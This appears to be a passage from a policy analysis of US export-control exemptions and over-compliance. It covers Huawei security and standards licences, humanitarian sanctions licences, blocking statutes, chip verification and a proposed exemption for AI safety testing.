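BIS made permanent the part of its Huawei licence that lets companies tell Huawei about flaws in its equipment, when this is part of security research needed to keep existing networks reliable. Twelve of the 25 comments BIS received came from individuals or anonymous writers who wanted the whole licence ended at once, while the other thirteen, from companies and trade associations, wanted it to continue. In *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), BIS found the companies' security arguments "particularly persuasive", because a flaw in one maker's phones can expose everyone on the network.

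The permanent exception covers information about a flaw but not the general supply of software updates. An American company can tell Huawei that a program is unsafe but may need a licence to send the fixed version, unless the fix is public.

### Three attempts to bring engineers back

Technical standards let one company's phone work on another's network. Engineers from competing companies write them together, sharing unpublished technology as they work. After Huawei's listing, American companies held back from meetings that Huawei attended, and BIS tried three times to reassure them.

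| Rule | Which listed parties it covered | What companies could share | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Low-level technology, to write or revise a standard | Whether any other listed company was in the room |
| September 2022 | All those listed under the usual provision, § 744.11 | Also low-level software and some encryption | Whether anyone present was listed under another provision, and whether work on finished standards counted |
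| July 2024 | All | The same items | Whether an item is low-level, and whether the standard is public or meant to be |

"Low-level" here means items that BIS classifies as EAR99 or controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. The exception covers only these items and some encryption, so it excludes the designs of advanced chips.

BIS's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) describes a practical problem that made the 2020 rule fail. In some international bodies, participants must declare their country but not their employer. An American engineer therefore could not tell whether another participant worked for Huawei, with which she could share technology, or for another listed company, with which she could not. Companies also had to keep checking membership lists against the Entity List, which BIS could change at any time.

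The 2022 rule did not fully solve this, because it covered only listings under § 744.11, and BIS had added more than 400 parties under other provisions since June 2020. Gesmer Updegrove's *Dept. of Commerce Gives Industry What It Asked For Regarding Entity List* (2022), a law firm's alert, said that "the way is clear" for most standards bodies to let listed companies take part fully. But six of the nine relevant comments on the rule said that export controls were still discouraging American participation. One commenter expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed party might attend.

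In the Federal Register in July 2024, BIS agreed that its 2022 exception was "not broad enough" and took qualifying standards work outside the export rules. Engineers still have to know what they are sharing and why, but they no longer have to know who is receiving it.

There is little evidence on whether Americans returned to standards bodies. BIS reported that companies had stopped sharing information there but gave no figures, and there seems to be no published count of American participation since the 2024 rule. The international system did hold together, and RCR Wireless, a trade publication, credited the early permissions with keeping 3GPP, the body that sets mobile phone standards, unified.

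Influence within 3GPP may have shifted anyway. In *Who steps into the void?*, Chen tracked proposals from 67 companies outside the dispute across 535 of its meetings. Companies gained influence after the sanctions on Huawei if they had the technology to replace one side or could act as a go-between. If those companies keep their new positions, American engineers could return to the meetings without recovering their old influence.

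### Humanitarian licences and the banks

General licences have a longer record in sanctions. American law has allowed sales of food and medicine to Iran since 2000, and a general licence covers most of them. Many banks refused to handle the payments anyway. After the United States tightened its sanctions on Iran in 2018, Human Rights Watch found that companies and banks were turning down trade that the exemptions allowed.

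A bank earns perhaps a few thousand dollars for handling a shipment of medicine. It has to check the buyer, the buyer's bank and the shipper, and a mistake could cost it many millions. A general licence makes the sale legal but leaves the bank to prove that the sale qualified.

In 2020, the United States and Switzerland launched an arrangement that tried to directly reduce banks' fear of handling trade with Iran. Swiss exporters gave the US Treasury detailed information about their customers, and the Treasury assured the bank handling the payments in writing that they were acceptable. A trial shipment of cancer and transplant drugs worth about €2.3 million went through that January. Few deals followed, partly because Iran had trouble moving money to Switzerland. The assurance persuaded a bank to take part, but it covered only transactions that officials had examined, and examining them is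 slow.

In December 2022 the UN Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in its sanctions, and the Treasury added matching general licences to many of its own programmes. Banks no longer had to learn a different exemption for each country. Aid groups still report delayed and refused payments, so banks do not seem to have returned to handling aid payments in large numbers. Nobody knows, though, how many more payments they would have refused without the licences.

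### Laws that forbid compliance

Some governments have tried to make withdrawal illegal. The European Union's blocking statute of 1996 forbids EU companies to comply with certain American sanctions, mainly on Cuba and Iran. Companies can sue for losses that those sanctions cause them, or ask the European Commission for permission to comply. The statute does not cover the Entity List, so it does not stop a European host from dropping Zhipu.

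The EU extended its blocking statute in August 2018 to cover renewed American sanctions on Iran. The French oil company Total left a large Iranian gas project that same month. Total had far more to lose in the United States than from any penalty a European court was likely to impose.

Telekom Deutschland's dispute with Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, shows how hard it is to enforce the EU's blocking statute, which forbids companies to comply with certain American sanctions. Telekom cancelled the bank's phone and internet contracts in 2018, soon after the United States put the bank under sanctions. Its parent group made about half its revenue in the United States. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that a company may end a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests that it was complying with the American sanctions, it must prove otherwise. The court also told judges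 to weigh the customer's rights against the losses the company would face. The ruling gives companies a reason to end contracts without explanation and keep a commercial justification on file.

China's rules are broader. Since 2021 its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law has let Chinese companies sue anyone who helps to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against them. China can also punish companies by putting them on its Unreliable Entity List. PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, promised in 2020 to stop using suppliers that handled cotton from Xinjiang, and China added it to the list in February 2025. Since 2022 American law has presumed that goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour and barred their import, so PVH could not satisfy both governments with the same supply chain.

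In June 2026 Beijing responded to the Pentagon's longer list with its own. Xiong (2026), in *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list*, reported that nobody in any country may pass Chinese goods with military uses to the ten American companies on it, including the rare-earth producer MP Materials. A Malaysian distributor could now need an American licence to sell a server to Apex, and could break Chinese law by selling a Chinese component to MP Materials.

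A blocking law adds a cost to dropping a customer. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a doubtful account is worth −$50,000 to a seller. If dropping it carried a 1 per cent chance of a $10 million penalty in China, that would cost $100,000 on average, and the seller would lose less by keeping the account. The Chinese penalty is less likely to change the decision when American law clearly forbids the sale, because the expected American fine is much larger. Blocking laws could therefore reduce over-compliance more than they reduce compliance with clear legal bans. But a company that fears both governments can avoid the problem by taking on no new Chinese customers, and no court can easily order it to accept them.

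### What each proposal would change

The same example helps to compare other remedies, whose figures are also invented. The small account with unclear rules earned $200,000, cost $50,000 to check and carried a 1 per cent chance of a $20 million loss.

| Remedy | What changes | Value of the account | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | −$50,000 | Drop |
| Free customer checks | Checking costs nothing | $0 | Could go either way |
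| Clear guidance on what is allowed | Chance of a violation falls to 0.1% | $130,000 | Keep |
| Outside audit of the customer | Checking costs $120,000; chance falls to 0.2% | $40,000 | Keep |
| The same audit, with losses capped at $2 million for sellers that relied on it | Expected loss falls to $4,000 | $76,000 | Keep |
| Faster removal from the list | Nothing while the listing lasts | −$50,000 | Drop for now |

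Cheaper checks alone do not persuade the seller to keep this account, because the seller mainly fears the penalty. A more expensive check can persuade the seller if it makes a violation much less likely.

Published guidance is the easiest remedy for the government, and it worked for IEEE within days. But officials can withdraw guidance, as BIS did with its 2019 opinion on published material, or supersede it with a new rule, as BIS did with its cloud advice. That makes it a weaker basis than a regulation for a seller deciding on a five-year contract. Guidance can also frighten companies, as BIS's May 2025 warnings about training AI models for Chinese customers may have done.

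Faster removal would also help, because a component maker that expects a listing to end within a year has more reason to keep its design team together than one that expects it to be permanent. Removal currently requires a unanimous committee vote, but it can be quick when the listed company gives officials what they want. BIS listed Sandvine, a maker of internet monitoring equipment, in February 2024 and removed it eight months later, after it had begun leaving dozens of non-democratic countries. A fixed deadline for reviewing each listing would give other companies a similar incentive to change, though it might also encourage some to wait out the deadline instead.

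### An exemption for safety testing

An evaluator who tests a listed developer's AI system usually earns nothing from the developer. In the model, an account with no profit has a negative value unless both the checking cost and the feared penalty are close to zero. The evaluator may value the work for other reasons, but a university's lawyers may not. An exemption that required a lot of checking would therefore probably fail, as the first two standards rules did.

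Existing rules allow some work with listed companies. An exception in force since July 2024 lets an American evaluator share low-level testing software with Zhipu's engineers while they write a public standard for testing AI agents. It would not cover a private test of Zhipu's next model, because that test would not produce a public standard.

BIS could combine the standards rule with the security exception for Huawei. A safety exemption might let anyone give a listed developer test questions, test software, results and reports of dangerous behaviour, if the purpose is to find or fix a danger. It could exclude chips, model weights and advice on training. Three details would matter:

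- The Huawei exception applies to networks already in operation. A safety exemption limited to released models would miss the most useful tests, which take place before release.
- It should cover the repair as well as the report, so that an evaluator who finds a flaw can also supply a filter that blocks it.
- It should apply to every listed developer. An exemption for Zhipu alone would leave evaluators unsure about the others, as the 2020 standards rule did with Huawei.

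Such an exemption would remove the legal risk but not the fear of losing a grant. Funders such as the Pentagon would have to state separately that they will not penalise researchers for using the exemption.

### Audited checks in place of guesswork

Sellers often judge customers by country because they cannot see what happens to a server after delivery. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ten ways to check, each of which could be in use within about a year.

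| Method | What it checks | Their rating of its effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper customer checks | Hidden owners and links to listed companies, before the sale | Medium |
| Audits of those checks | Whether the seller did them properly | Medium |
| Comparing the stated use with the customer's business | Whether the order makes sense | Low |
| On-site inspections | Whether the chips are there | High |
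| Response-time tests | Roughly where a running chip is | High |

A response-time test relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second can be at most 100 kilometres away:

*Greatest distance = 200,000 km per second × 0.001 seconds ÷ 2 = 100 km*

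A chip in Johor could pass this location test with a server in Singapore, but a chip in Shenzhen could not. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $2.50 to $12.50 per chip if it covered a million chips. The test would make it much easier for a distributor to keep a small Malaysian customer, since the distributor could see that the customer's servers had stayed in Malaysia. But it works only once a chip is installed and connected, and it does not reveal what the customer is computing.

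Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. According to the indictment, they deceived inspectors with non-working replica servers that had copied serial numbers, and one of them posed as a law firm's assistant. So inspectors may have to switch the equipment on as well as read the labels.

BIS does not accredit outside auditors, so an audit today gives a seller evidence that it took care but no protection from a fine. Avellar and Grunewald suggest an accreditation system mainly because BIS has too few staff to do the checking itself. Accreditation could also reduce over-compliance if BIS promised lower penalties to sellers that relied on an accredited audit in good faith. Without that promise, an audit that raised doubts might add to a seller's worries. Auditors paid by the companies they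 check would have an incentive to be lenient, so BIS would need to re-check some of their work.

Audits suit cloud hosts too. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that hosts verify and report only customers whose total computing exceeds a threshold. They preferred this to a blanket ban, which they thought would push Chinese users towards other suppliers. A threshold for each customer would also protect small accounts better than the November 2026 rule, which limits a data centre's total capacity for Chinese customers. A university that rents ten chips would fall below the threshold, so a host would have no reason to drop it. Customers could still avoid the threshold by splitting large jobs between hosts.

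### Can companies abuse exemptions?

Listed companies have an interest in stretching any exemption. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) alleged that Futurewei, Huawei's American affiliate, acted as a proxy to promote Huawei's technology and standards. Futurewei joined the Internet Society in 2020, as Huawei dropped off its membership list, and took part in an event on "New IP", a proposed redesign of the internet that critics called authoritarian.

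This warning is about influence more than leaked technology. Futurewei is an American company and was not on the Entity List, so it did not need the standards exception. Excluding Huawei's engineers from meetings would not have kept Futurewei out, and if American companies had stayed away, fewer people would have been there to argue against New IP.

Safety reports carry a more direct risk. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. An American who privately warns Huawei about a flaw may therefore also inform the Chinese government, which could exploit the flaw before others fix it. A report that explains how to make an AI model write cyberattack tools could be misused in the same way. BIS accepted this kind of risk for Huawei because users of unrepaired equipment would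 otherwise stay exposed.

Officials could limit abuse of the exemption by requiring a licence for only the most dangerous details, such as a working method for making a pathogen. They could also ask evaluators to send the government a copy of what they share. Sending a copy afterwards takes a few minutes, whereas asking permission first could take longer than the gap between a model's completion and its release. But every extra condition gives a cautious lawyer another reason to refuse, so few evaluators might use an exemption strict enough to satisfy the House committee.
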